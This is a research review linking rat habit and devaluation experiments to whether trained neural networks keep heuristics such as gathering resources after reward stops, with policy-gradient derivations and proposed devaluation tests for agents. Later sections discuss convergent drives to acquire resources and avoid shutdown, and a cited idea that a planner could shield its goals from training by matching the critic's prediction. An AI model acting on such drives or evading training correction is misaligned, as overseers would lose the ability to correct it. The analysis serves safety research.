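Steinfeld tested sixteen rats that had each earned 360 pellets by pressing, half of which had since learned to reject the pellets. In the first minute of a half-hour reacquisition test in the chamber where they had trained, the two groups pressed about equally. Over the whole session, the rats with the aversion pressed far less. In a similar experiment with only 90 rewarded presses, rats with the aversion pressed less even in the first minute. The heavily trained rats seem to have needed to encounter the pellets again before they changed their behaviour, and the change took only minutes.

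Experimenters have produced an exception with drugs. Nelson and Killcross (2013), in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, gave 32 rats a daily injection of amphetamine for a week. After a week without injections, the rats learned to press a lever for a sweet solution and earned 120 rewards over three sessions, too few to form a habit in rats that haven't had amphetamine. Before each of these sessions, half the rats received eticlopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and the other half a salt solution. The experimenters then paired the reward with illness for half of each group, and tested all the rats without drugs.

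Both groups ignored devaluation when pressing brought no reward. When pressing was rewarded, the rats that had received only amphetamine pressed less if they had an aversion to the reward. But among the rats that had received both drugs, those with an aversion kept pressing as much as those without one, even though each rewarded press delivered something that had made them ill.

These rats had learned the aversion. When they could drink freely, they drank an average of 4.2 millilitres, compared with 7.0 for rats without an aversion, and they less often checked the place where the reward arrived. Nelson and Killcross call the rats' pressing compulsive. However, the rats still drank more than half as much as those without an aversion, so the reward may have kept some appeal. Each condition also had only eight rats. Rats that received eticlopride without amphetamine did press less in reacquisition,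 but their dose was less than half as large, so it isn't certain that the effect requires both drugs.

Persisting despite bad consequences is different from having a habit. In *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*, rats that worked for cocaine out of habit were no more likely than others to persist when the experimenters began punishing them. The rats that persisted tended to act out of habit afterwards, while those that gave in had become more goal-directed. But some of the persistent rats were also goal-directed, and may have wanted cocaine enough to accept the punishment.

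### Surprising food

A habit can also become goal-directed again without the animal learning that the behaviour now has a bad result. Bouton recalls setting out for the grocery store one Sunday and driving to the laboratory out of habit, but was able to change course after realising the mistake.

If habits form because animals stop paying attention to what they are doing, a surprise might restore that attention. To test this, Bouton and colleagues (2020) trained rats extensively to press a lever for either grain or sucrose pellets. Half the rats then had a single session in which pressing unexpectedly earned the other pellet, while the rest had an ordinary session. The experimenters then devalued the original pellets. This reduced pressing in the rats that had experienced the switch, but had no effect on those that had always earned the same food.

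In another of these experiments, the surprise was a meal unrelated to the lever. After establishing a habit and devaluing the pellets, the experimenters gave some rats a different kind of pellet in their home cages for half an hour just before the test. Devaluation reduced pressing in these rats but not in rats that had no unexpected meal. The meal may have made the rats less hungry, but this can't explain the effect of devaluation, because the comparison rats without an aversion ate the same meal.

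Surprising food also explains an odd result from the same laboratory. Shipman and colleagues trained rats extensively on one response and, towards the end of this training, began teaching them a second response in another chamber. The first response should have become a habit, but it was still sensitive to devaluation. Trask and colleagues found that the first response did become a habit if they left out the second, or taught it only after training on the first had finished. Free pellets in the other chamber, on the same days as the last training sessions, were enough to make the first response goal-directed again, even if the rats learned no second response.

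This complicates experiments that devalue a food by letting animals eat their fill just before the test. An unexpected meal may restore goal-directed control as well as lower the food's value, so the experimenter could miss a habit that existed before the meal. Garr and Delamater used this method with the rats that stayed goal-directed after 60 days. Their result may still be right, but devaluing the food with illness instead would avoid the problem.

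### A different chamber

Steinfeld tested whether a change of place could have the same effect, using two sets of chambers with different smells and floors. Sixteen rats first earned 90 pellets by pressing a lever in one chamber, then 360 in the other. Steinfeld devalued the pellets in both chambers, then tested the rats in each without food. Devaluation had no significant effect in the second chamber, where the rats had trained longer. In the first, it reduced pressing, as if the rats had never had the extra training.

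The results are weak evidence that the same response was a habit in one chamber and goal-directed in the other. The analysis, which left out one rat that pressed unusually often, showed no reliable difference between the effects of devaluation in the two chambers.

A follow-up with 48 rats makes the interpretation more plausible. After the same two stages of training, half the rats were tested in a third chamber where they had never pressed a lever. Their pressing was goal-directed there too, so leaving the place where the habit formed seems to be enough, even if the animal doesn't return to where it first learned the response.

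Thrailkill and Bouton's 2015 experiments fit this less well, because moving their heavily trained rats weakened the habit without making the behaviour goal-directed. Those rats had trained in only one chamber, while the rats in the follow-up had begun in one chamber and formed the habit in another. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because other rats in Steinfeld's experiments also trained in only one chamber and became sensitive to devaluation when they were moved.

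### A longer test without food

A habit may end even in the same chamber if the test lasts long enough. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, trained 20 rats until each had earned about 450 deliveries of sucrose solution. They then gave the rats free sucrose on three days, followed by lithium chloride for half and a harmless injection for the rest. The next day, the rats could press for ten minutes without earning anything.

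For the first five minutes, the two groups pressed about equally. In the last five minutes, the rats with an aversion pressed significantly less than the others. The effect of devaluation also differed significantly between the two halves of the test.

The researchers had predicted this from their theory that habits are action sequences, which break up once average reward has fallen far enough. They acknowledge that the absence of sucrose could instead act as a change of context, or signal to the rat that its surroundings had become unpredictable. A cached value alone does not explain the result, because the value of pressing should fall at the same rate in both groups when neither receives sucrose.

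One of Steinfeld's experiments found almost the reverse. Sixteen heavily trained rats moved to a new chamber, where pressing earned nothing for four sessions. Devaluation reduced pressing in the first session but had no detectable effect in the second or third. Steinfeld finds this hard to explain. The experiment could easily have missed a remaining effect, because each group had only eight rats and pressing was declining. Still, it doesn't support the idea that longer extinction always makes behaviour more goal-directed.

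### What comes back after extinction

Steinfeld ran that experiment to study renewal, the return of an extinguished response when an animal leaves the place where extinction happened. In the most common design, a rat learns to press in chamber A, stops in chamber B after pressing no longer brings food, and then returns to chamber A. It usually starts pressing again, even though pressing has not brought food since.

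Free food can also bring back an extinguished response. These effects suggest that extinction suppresses the response without erasing the original learning, as with Pavlovian cues.

After training in chamber A and extinction in a second chamber, rats press again when they return to A or enter a third chamber. They also press again in a new chamber after training and extinction have both taken place in A. The fact that the rats used to eat in A therefore can't explain every case. The most widely accepted explanation is that during extinction the animal learns not to make a particular response in a particular place.

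Todd and colleagues tested this by training rats on two responses in one chamber, then training and extinguishing one response in a second chamber and the other in a third. Each response had a signal, which differed between chambers. When the experimenters later presented the original signals in the second and third chambers, rats made each response less in the chamber where it had been extinguished. The rats had learned to withhold a particular response in a particular chamber, and this learning carried over to a different signal.

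Renewed behaviour can also resemble the original in detail. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* reports that when responding returned, it followed the spatial pattern that the rats had developed while earning rewards.

Steinfeld asked whether pressing that returns after extinction in another place is still the habit or goal-directed action it was before. In 32 rats with brief training, pressing returned in the original chamber and was still sensitive to devaluation. In the 16 heavily trained rats, it returned and was still insensitive. Both habits and goal-directed actions can therefore return largely unchanged.

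That doesn't quite show that a habit can survive extinction. The heavily trained rats were sensitive to devaluation when extinction began in chamber B, so at least some of the pressing they gave up there was goal-directed. The habit may have been largely inactive because the sights and smells that evoked it were missing. A stronger test would be to extinguish the habit in chamber A, wait several weeks, and check whether pressing returned there and was still insensitive to devaluation.

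Bouton describes another experiment with Steinfeld in which the final test took place in a third chamber. The response returned there whether the rats had trained briefly or extensively, but this time it was goal-directed in both cases, so the habit had not carried over to the new chamber.

### Suppressed or erased

These results bear on whether a rat that forms a habit still knows what its behaviour produces. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, a rat's memory holds a few recent samples, each recording how often it pressed and how much food it received over a stretch of time. Each new sample replaces the oldest. Goal-directed control depends on the correlation between presses and food across the samples in memory.

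Suppose the memory holds four samples. Early in training, a rat might press 5, 10, 15 and 20 times and receive 0, 1, 1 and 2 pellets. The correlation between presses and pellets is about 0.95, so the rat has good evidence that pressing more brings more food. After long practice on an interval schedule, it might press 30, 31, 29 and 30 times and receive 1, 2, 2 and 1 pellets. The memory no longer holds the early samples, and the correlation is now 0.

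Bouton argues that a habit only suppresses the knowledge behind goal-directed action, so the animal keeps both kinds of learning. In Bouton's view, the surroundings where the habit formed evoke the response directly and suppress any thought of the food. Other surroundings don't have this effect, so the older knowledge can guide behaviour again. By contrast, according to Bouton, the version of the theory that Perez and Dickinson published in 2020 explicitly assumes that learning a habit erases this knowledge.

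Extinction works similarly, since what an animal learns second is often tied more closely to a place than what it learned first. Surprising food is harder to fit into this account. Bouton suggests it may act as a change of context or restore attention to behaviour that has led to food, but regards the second idea as more speculative.

Recovery is weaker evidence against erasure when the rats could have relearned that pressing had consequences. Rats that unexpectedly earned a different pellet had a whole session to do so. Extinction might also allow some relearning. As food disappears and pressing slows, the memory could briefly contain some samples with many presses and some food, and others with few presses and no food, which would restore a positive correlation between pressing and food.

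The unexpected meal and the move to a third chamber are much harder to explain this way. Neither gave the rats any new experience of pressing for food, yet their pressing immediately depended on how much they now valued the original pellets. They must have kept some knowledge of what pressing produced. Adding a separate memory for each chamber to Perez and Dickinson's theory wouldn't explain the result in a chamber where the rats had never earned anything.

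Experiments on the brain support the same conclusion. In *Habitual responding for alcohol depends upon both AMPA and D2 receptor signaling*, rats with extended training sought alcohol regardless of its current value. Blocking either AMPA or D2 receptors in the dorsolateral striatum, the region that habits seem to depend on, restored goal-directed control. A drug can't teach a rat what a lever does, so the rats must still have known.

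The theory of Daw and colleagues already allows for recovery, because the planner and the cached values coexist and either can take control. Bouton objects that theories of this kind don't yet explain why a change of place should determine which one does. If the planner's estimates had become less certain than the cached values in one chamber, there is no obvious reason for them to be more certain in a chamber the animal has never seen, unless the cached values don't apply there.

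### Whether habits last longer than other behaviour

In *Habit and persistence* (2024), a selective review of behaviour that counts as habitual under the devaluation test, Bouton examined the common belief that habits are persistent. The review covers whether habits are slower to extinguish than goal-directed actions, harder to change when their consequences change, more likely to return later, less affected by a new context, or permanent. Bouton found surprisingly little evidence that habits are more persistent in these ways, and in a new context they are weaker than goal-directed actions.

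Bouton also concludes that methods for making behaviour persistent don't necessarily work by making it habitual. For example, animals usually keep responding for longer in extinction if they were rewarded only some of the time, but in experiments by Thrailkill and colleagues, giving rats food after only half the tones kept them goal-directed. Bouton suggests that habits may serve to make behaviour automatic and efficient in a particular place, rather than durable.

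There is some evidence, though not much, that habits resist a change in consequences. Overtrained rats kept pressing a lever even when each press postponed their sucrose. But they had earned three times as many rewards as the rats that learned to hold back, and long practice might make behaviour hard to change whether or not it is a habit.

Trask's method could separate the two. An experimenter could train all the rats for the same length of time, restore goal-directed control in half of them by giving them free pellets in another chamber, and then stop giving food to all the rats without devaluing it. If habits are more durable, the rats still pressing out of habit should take longer to stop.

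## Whether trained networks keep heuristics as habits or as learned values

A rat stops working for a light when food no longer follows it. If a trained network's broad heuristics depend on the same kind of learned value, they should also fade once reward stops supporting them. That would reassure anyone worried about networks that gather resources or avoid being stopped. The argument has four steps:

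1. Training on many tasks reinforces broad heuristics, such as gathering resources.
2. The learned value of intermediate states, such as having resources, keeps these heuristics going.
3. That value fades when the states no longer lead to reward.
4. So the heuristics fade when reward stops supporting them.

### Where the heuristics would come from

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) support the claim that training reinforces such heuristics. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, they argue that networks are more likely to learn goals that are consistently correlated with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing a goal of acquiring them. The correlation needn't be perfect, because a network might learn the goal together with a few narrow exceptions.

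Ngo and colleagues add that goals which earn reward on many training tasks will probably be useful after training too, for much the same reasons. Gathering resources could then become a convergent drive, a tendency that helps with almost any goal and that the network follows without working out each time why it helps. They present this as a prediction about future systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rogue AIs* how a means could become an end, which they call intrinsification. People first want money for what it buys, but it comes before something pleasant so often that many come to want it for itself. They think the same could happen to an AI system if certain conditions often accompany success at its goals, though they call this part of their work speculative. The money example also can't show whether such a value would last without continued reward, because money still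 buys things.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a different mistake, in the reward itself. Developers often build a reward function from people's choices, but people choose many things for what they lead to. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. A standard method can treat that choice as a liking for vegetables and reward the system for serving them.

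In the main example, a system must pass through an undesirable intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, then wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal has a value of 100, each attempt takes about 100 steps, and each step in the intermediate state has a value of -1. Pursuing the goal then yields an average of about 1 per step. If the learned reward function wrongly assigns 5 to each step in the intermediate state, the best policy under that function is to stay there forever, which yields -1 per step by the person's own standard.

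The faulty function never stops rewarding that system, so the result isn't evidence about whether a heuristic would outlast its reward. It does show how a reward that developers never intended could continue indefinitely.

### Whether learned value keeps the behaviour going

Learned value helps to explain how an animal masters a task with several steps. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* models an animal that must perform a chain of correct actions to get a reward at the end. The state just before the reward becomes a conditioned reinforcer, which can then reinforce the action that leads to it, and value spreads back in this way to the start of the chain. If only the final reward could reinforce behaviour, the animal would never learn the early steps, because a correct early step brings no more immediate reward than a wrong one.

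An animal might need these values to learn the chain but not to continue it. Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing the lever regardless of the current value of sucrose. If training entrenches heuristics in a similar way, the learned value of having resources could fade while the network kept gathering them.

The strength of this objection depends on what a habit is. If the rats had a cached value for pressing, unrewarded presses would lower it, and the reassuring argument would need only a small change. The objection is much stronger if training can store a tendency to act without storing any value.

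Animals may sometimes adjust their behaviour directly, without first learning values. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compared two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward that followed a cue. A model that adjusted behaviour directly fitted the data better than one that first learned values. This is modest evidence, since a different value model might have fitted better. Developers choose the learning rule for artificial networks, so it doesn't have to be inferred from behaviour.

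### How a policy can outlast its critic

Many reinforcement-learning systems have a policy, which selects actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic guides training, but the policy can work without it afterwards. Ngo and colleagues envisage a single large network that contains both.

The critic's estimates fade without reward, much as the value of the light did, but the policy follows a different rule. Suppose it chooses between gathering resources and doing something else, and stores a number, called a preference, for each option. If the preference for gathering is higher by g, the network gathers with probability 1/(1 + e^−g). A gap of 4 gives a probability of 0.98.

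After each action, a policy-gradient method changes the preferences in proportion to δ ∇log π. Here π is the probability of the action the network took, ∇log π points in the direction that raises that probability fastest, and δ is the reward minus a baseline, usually the critic's estimate. The action becomes more likely if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative.

Now suppose that no action earns anything, and that the baseline depends only on the situation. Then δ is the same whatever the network does, and the average update, weighted by how often the network takes each action, is:

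δ Σ π ∇log π = δ Σ ∇π = δ ∇(Σ π) = δ ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the method can't make every action less likely. If all actions turn out worse than expected by the same amount, it doesn't favour one over another.

For example, if the critic still predicts a reward of 1, δ is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap of 4 shrinks by about 0.0036 each time the network gathers resources and grows by about 0.196 each time it does something else. Because the network gathers about 98% of the time, these changes cancel out on average. Chance can still move the gap either way in a single run, but the individual changes get smaller as the critic's prediction falls to zero.

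In a task with several steps, δ may differ between actions for a while, because many critics evaluate an action partly by the estimated value of the situation it leads to. If the critic still assigns a high value to having resources, gathering them produces a higher δ than the alternative, even without reward, and the policy shifts further towards gathering. When that estimate fades, it stops shifting the policy, but the earlier shift remains.

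The push could also reverse. The network often reaches the state of having resources, so the critic may quickly correct its value estimate for that state while keeping an outdated high estimate for a state the network rarely visits. The rarely visited state would then look better for a time, and the policy would move towards it.

Some training methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), have no critic. Developers use GRPO to improve reasoning in language models. The model produces several responses to the same question, and GRPO scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If all the responses earn the same reward, they all score 0 and the group produces no update, so random differences between the responses can't change the policy.

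*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this complete loss of signal in 28–45% of training batches when models were trained on mathematical problems. It happens when the answers are all wrong or all right. Adding invented rewards to the calculation reduced the problem by shifting the average so that the real responses no longer score 0.

That repair wouldn't reliably remove a heuristic if none of the network's possible actions earned reward. The real responses would all get the same negative score, and equal scores largely cancel out on average, as they do in the case with a critic.

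*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that if the rewards for an input barely vary, the expected update from that input is close to zero, however good or bad the responses are. This also holds for PPO, a common method that uses a critic. The condition resembles the one in Dickinson's explanation of habits, where reward no longer varies with behaviour.

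A simpler actor-critic, as systems with both parts are called, does unlearn when reward stops, but only up to a limit. It adjusts the preference for the chosen action alone, adding the learning rate times δ. Suppose the critic's estimate, V, starts at 1 and both parts have a learning rate of 0.1. The first unrewarded choice lowers the preference by 0.1 and V to 0.9. The next lowers the preference by only 0.09, because the critic now expects less. The total reduction is:

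0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1 × 10 = 1

If the network gathers resources every time, all of this unlearning falls on gathering:

| Unrewarded choices | Critic's estimate | Preference gap | Probability of gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3.35 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 3.12 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 3.01 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The critic's estimate disappears, but the network still gathers resources 95% of the time. If it sometimes takes another action, part of the unlearning applies to that action instead, and the gap stays wider than 3. Overtrained rats eventually stop pressing the lever when no food comes, so a policy like this would be more persistent than the rats' habit.

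The gap can shrink by at most the critic's initial estimate times the ratio of the policy's learning rate to the critic's. With an initial estimate of 1 and a policy that learned ten times as fast as the critic, the limit would be 10, more than enough to remove a gap of 4. The policy therefore changes less when the critic learns quickly, because the errors that drive the policy's updates soon disappear.

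### What would still move the policy

The policy-gradient method shifts the policy away from gathering resources if that action is penalized or another is rewarded. An equal penalty for every action would again cancel out on average.

Training can be slow to close the gap even when the alternative earns more reward. In the two-action example, if the alternative earns 1 more than gathering and the learning rate is 0.1, average updates take about 310 steps to close a gap of 4 and about 15,000 to close a gap of 8. When the gap is large, the network rarely tries the alternative, so the higher reward has little influence.

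*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows how slowly a policy can recover from a bad starting point. The policy chose among three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and began with a 94% chance of taking the worst and a 1% chance of taking the best. Ordinary policy-gradient training drew it towards a suboptimal choice, and it needed more than 7,000 updates to escape. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a simulation in which a policy with a bad starting point spent about eight million updates near a suboptimal choice.

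The delay has two causes. The policy's preference for a rare action grows slowly, because the growth is proportional to how often the policy takes that action. Worse actions can also lower the average reward, which makes the entrenched action look good by comparison and strengthens it further. Mei and Osband's method reduces the influence of rare, harmful actions and escapes the entrenched action much faster, so the persistence comes partly from the training method.

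GRPO has a similar difficulty with rare alternatives. If a model gives the better response 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight responses won't include it. If all the responses in such a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choices, can weaken a heuristic even when nothing else earns reward. With only the bonus left, the best policy chooses every action equally often. But a small bonus weakens a strong preference slowly. In the two-action example, a bonus with a weight of 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 average updates to reduce the gap from 4 to 1, which lowers the probability of gathering from 0.98 to 0.73.

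Developers sometimes add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. The penalty would weaken a heuristic the earlier version lacked but help preserve one it already had. He et al. set this penalty to zero in their experiments and describe doing so as standard practice.

The two-action example also leaves out shared weights. A large network uses many of the same weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, in different situations, so training on one task can change what it does in another. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* reports that inputs with almost no variation in reward contribute little to an update compared with other inputs. If gathering resources stopped earning reward on some tasks, whether the network kept gathering them could depend largely on what it learned from the remaining tasks.

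Training on those remaining tasks might weaken the heuristic by accident or sustain it. If gathering resources still leads to reward in most of them, as Ngo and colleagues' argument suggests, shared weights could keep the heuristic strong even where it no longer does.

### A drive that finds new means

A convergent drive would have to do more than repeat an old response. A network might learn to gather resources by collecting tokens in a game, then later need to gather them by requesting a larger budget or renting computers. A habit of collecting tokens wouldn't help, just as a habit of pressing a lever doesn't help a rat find food in a maze. A convergent drive is also most worrying if it persists in new settings, where an animal's habits can weaken.

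Learned values are more flexible than habits. The rats in Parkinson and colleagues' experiment learned a new response to obtain a cue they already valued. A network that valued having resources could likewise look for whatever produced them in a new setting. This is a strong reply to the habit objection, because the behaviour people worry about looks more like seeking something valuable than repeating a routine.

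The reply is less decisive if a network can have a goal habit, in which it repeatedly chooses the same goal but can vary the means. Networks can also apply what they learn very broadly. Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, a language model that was trained to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. Training may therefore reinforce a response as general as "obtain more of what this task requires", which could produce different actions in different settings.

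Even if the drive works like a learned value, it need not fade like one. The error-correction rule uses a single number to explain both why a rat will learn a new response to turn on a light and why it loses interest in the light when the food stops.

A network's policy could contain an estimate of how useful resources are and use it to choose new ways of getting them. But policy-gradient training would change that estimate only as far as this made better-rewarded actions more likely. If no action earned more reward than another, the average update would still be zero. The value the critic assigns to resources could therefore fall to zero while the policy kept selecting actions that obtain them.

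The reassuring argument therefore holds only if the same value can both guide new behaviour and decline as prediction errors correct it. Some systems choose actions by looking up cached action values that training keeps correcting, and the argument is much stronger for them. But in a system that trains its policy directly, a drive's flexibility is not enough evidence that it will fade.

### When the weights stop changing

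The habit and learned-value accounts both describe what happens while learning continues. An animal keeps learning during an experiment, but developers often stop training a network before people use it. Its weights then stay fixed, so neither a habit nor a learned value can weaken, no matter how many attempts to gather resources go unrewarded.

On this view, neither rat is a good model for a network in use. The network would keep responding to the same input as it did when training ended, apart from any randomness in how it chooses actions. This persistence wouldn't depend on how long the network had trained or on whether it stored a value.

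Ngo and colleagues assume, mainly for simplicity, that training and use are separate. They note that further training might adapt a network to new conditions, but they don't expect it to remove the problem, because both the world and the network keep changing. Further training can also correct a harmful heuristic too late. In one case they cite, an agent that continued to learn cut down all the trees in its simulated environment before it learned to leave some to regrow.

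Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI systems' goals can drift if the systems adapt continually. They think continual adaptation is likely because developers will update systems with new information and build new versions. Continued learning would let a system acquire new goals, but it could also let old ones fade. Whether the reassuring argument applies therefore depends partly on how a company maintains its systems. A model that is updated every few months may fall somewhere between one that stays fixed and one that learns continually.

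A network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour in response to instructions, error messages and the results of earlier actions, if these are part of its input. Ngo and colleagues also cite evidence that a language model can represent reward prediction errors internally, and that these representations affect its behaviour. Such a model might gather resources less and less during a long task if gathering earned no reward.

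If the weights hadn't changed, though, the model would begin the next task as it began the last one, unless it had a record of what happened. The heuristic could seem to fade during one task and then return in full in the next, much as an extinguished response can return when a rat leaves the place where extinction happened.

### Gathering resources as part of a plan

A network may also gather resources because it predicts that they will help. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward only for avoiding the seekers, but they learned to build shelters from nearby objects. We can't tell from the hiders' success whether building was a trained response, a way to reach a situation they valued, or part of a plan.

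Ngo and colleagues say that a network plans towards a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to the outcomes it favours. Such a network doesn't need a separate drive to gather resources. A network planning how to fetch coffee might avoid being switched off simply because it couldn't fetch the coffee otherwise. They consider it an important open question how far networks plan without a built-in planning procedure.

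We would expect different behavior from a system that plans. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that a system with a model of the world can often adjust to a local change, such as a closed route, without much new learning.

A planning network should therefore stop gathering resources as soon as it learns that they no longer help, even if gathering earned reward throughout training. It should also gather them in an unfamiliar setting where it predicts they will help, even if it has never earned reward for gathering there. If reward stopped, the network should keep gathering as long as it had the same goal and resources still served that goal.

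This isn't especially reassuring, because resources are useful for many goals. A planner might stop seeking them in an experiment that makes them useless, then seek them again in the next task. Ngo and colleagues also suggest that a sufficiently aware planner could protect its goals during training by choosing actions whose reward is about equal to the critic's prediction, since these change the policy little. This is speculative, but it depends on the same fact as the policy-gradient result, that a δ of zero produces no update.

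These explanations make different predictions, some of which apply only when the weights are fixed:

| Why the network gathers resources | Reward ends, but training continues | Resources become useless, with weights fixed | A new setting requires new means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit stored in the policy | Gathering continues unless another influence changes the policy. | Gathering continues where the situation resembles training. | The old response may appear, but the network doesn't search for another. |
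| Learned value | Gathering fades if training corrects the value, as it does in a critic. | Gathering continues, because nothing lowers the stored value. | The network looks for new means. |
| Planning | Gathering continues while resources help with the network's goal. | Gathering stops once the network has evidence that resources no longer help. | The network looks for new means if it predicts that resources will help. |

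If a network with fixed weights keeps gathering resources that have become useless, the cause could be a habit or a learned value. It could even be a plan, if nothing in the input shows that the resources are useless. A goal habit would also make the last column harder to interpret, because it could lead the network to search for new means without storing any value for having resources.

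## What tests on trained networks show

The devaluation test psychologists use with rats could help experimenters find out why a network keeps gathering resources. No published experiment on networks seems to include every step a fair version needs, though several include some.

### A devaluation test for a network

An experimenter can devalue sucrose for a rat because the sucrose's value depends on the rat's appetite. A network has no appetite and may never receive its reward as input, so the experimenter needs an outcome that is separate from the reward.

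Suppose a network controls an agent that can press two buttons. The left button produces blue tokens and the right button produces red ones, and the agent can later exchange either kind for points at a shop. The points are the reward and the tokens are the outcomes. If the shop stops accepting blue tokens, they become worthless, even though the buttons still work as before.

A fair test would then go like this:

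1. Train some copies of the network briefly and others for much longer.
2. Away from the buttons, let half the copies in each group learn that blue tokens have become worthless, and the other half that red tokens have.
3. Offer each copy free tokens of both colours, to check that it turns down the worthless ones.
4. Bring back the buttons, but hide what they produce and allow no learning.
5. Let the buttons produce visible tokens again, allow learning, and record how quickly the pressing changes.

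If long training creates a habit, the briefly trained copies will press less for the worthless tokens in step 4, but the heavily trained copies will press as much as before, even though they turned those tokens down in step 3.

Before the test, the network has to learn that the shop no longer accepts blue tokens. Otherwise, even a perfect planner would keep pressing the left button because it would still expect blue tokens to buy something, and continued pressing would not be evidence of a habit.

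*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a test of this kind and gives two ways to devalue the outcome. The experimenter can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate training phase, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Extra training may change a network's behaviour for unrelated reasons, so the other half of the copies should get the same amount of training with red tokens. A written notice should give the new prices without mentioning the buttons, because otherwise a language model that stops pressing them might only be following an instruction.

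Step 3 guards against weak devaluation, which may have been mistaken for habit in some experiments on people. If the system has a critic, the experimenter can also measure learned value separately from behaviour by checking whether the critic's value estimate for holding blue tokens has fallen.

A language model can infer a new rule from examples in its input even when its weights are frozen, as Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe explain in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025). So despite the freezing in step 4, the model could still learn during the test if its input included the result of each press.

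Experimenters can copy a network exactly and test it thousands of times, so they can measure its behavior more precisely than a test on ten rats allows. But those tests cover only one network. Another network with a different random start might behave differently, so experimenters need to train several networks independently for each length of training.

### Moving or cutting the reward

Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents have come closest to this design. In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022), Sargent, Barry and colleagues trained simple agents for 10,000 episodes to find a goal in a grid, then moved the goal and trained them for 10,000 more. Agents with cached action values kept going to the old location for a long time.

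The agents could not know that the goal had moved until they reached the empty location, and they kept learning from feedback throughout. Although their behaviour looks like a habit, the experiment measured how quickly behaviour changes through relearning, which corresponds to step 5 without the earlier steps.

In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues gave agents the missing information. Their agents first learned a LoCA (local change adaptation) task with two exits, one giving a reward of 4 and the other a reward of 2. In their grid, each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 3%, so the exit with the larger reward was the better choice unless it was at least about 23 steps further away.

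The experimenters then cut the reward at one exit from 4 to 1 and placed the agent near that exit, behind a one-way passage, so that it saw nothing else. Finally, they started the agent between the two exits and checked where it went. An agent that could combine the new reward with what it already knew would go straight to the exit with a reward of 2.

The LoCA regret measures how much more training an agent needs before it does this reliably. An agent that learned a model of the grid and planned thoroughly with it had a regret of 0, even when it learned the model slowly. An agent that used Q-learning, a standard way to learn cached action values, had a regret equivalent to about 39,500 training steps of complete failure.

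This procedure resembles making a rat ill from sucrose away from the lever. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They checked only whether an agent's behaviour became nearly optimal across the whole environment while its training was confined to the area around the changed exit. They froze learning during each test.

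Agents with a model of the world could still fail. In one grid, three agents with learned models did about equally well on the original task, but only one changed its route. That agent updated its value estimates for places chosen at random, including distant ones. An agent that updated only the estimate for its current location never revised its estimates for the rest of the grid.

PlaNet and DreamerV2, two systems that learn models from images, also failed. Wan and colleagues examined the rewards DreamerV2's model predicted and found two causes. One arose when the system kept its old recorded experience. It went on training on examples in which the exit gave a reward of 4, and so overestimated the new reward. It would have failed the check in step 3.

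When the experimenters cleared those recordings, the system learned the new reward correctly but lost what it had learned about rewards elsewhere. It could then predict that one exit gave a low reward, but not where to find a higher one. These results concern learned value as well as behaviour, and they show that neither failure was a habit.

Sarsa, a simpler agent in the grid experiment, behaved more like the overtrained rat. It had cached values and no model, and it experienced the reduced reward only near the exit. When Wan and colleagues started it elsewhere, it still went to that exit, because its values for those starting places hadn't changed. But an agent like this ignores the change after either short or long training, so its behaviour isn't evidence that overtraining creates habits.

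In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) deleted only old recordings of situations close to the new one. PlaNet and DreamerV2 then adapted much better, so their earlier persistence came largely from how they stored experience. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes harder versions of the test, with random rewards and, in one version, changes in how actions move the agent.

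*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent based on DreamerV3, a later version of the same system. The agent monitors its own prediction errors and discards outdated recordings when it detects a change, but the paper addresses changes in how the environment works, not changes in reward.

An agent can also pass a devaluation test without planning. Some of Sargent and colleagues' agents used a successor representation, which records how often the agent expects to reach each place and stores the reward at each place separately. If a path leads to a room with $10 and the money there drops to $1, the path's value (expected visits × reward) immediately falls from 1 × 10 to 1 × 1.

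Now suppose the money stays where it is, but a door near the end of the path leads to a different room that holds only $1. If the agent sees only that last part of the path, its record for the start still points to the old room, so it still values the path at $10. Carvalho and colleagues explain that such an agent adapts quickly to changed rewards but not to changed routes. A test for planning therefore has to change where actions lead as well as the rewards.

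### Simpler versions of Atari games

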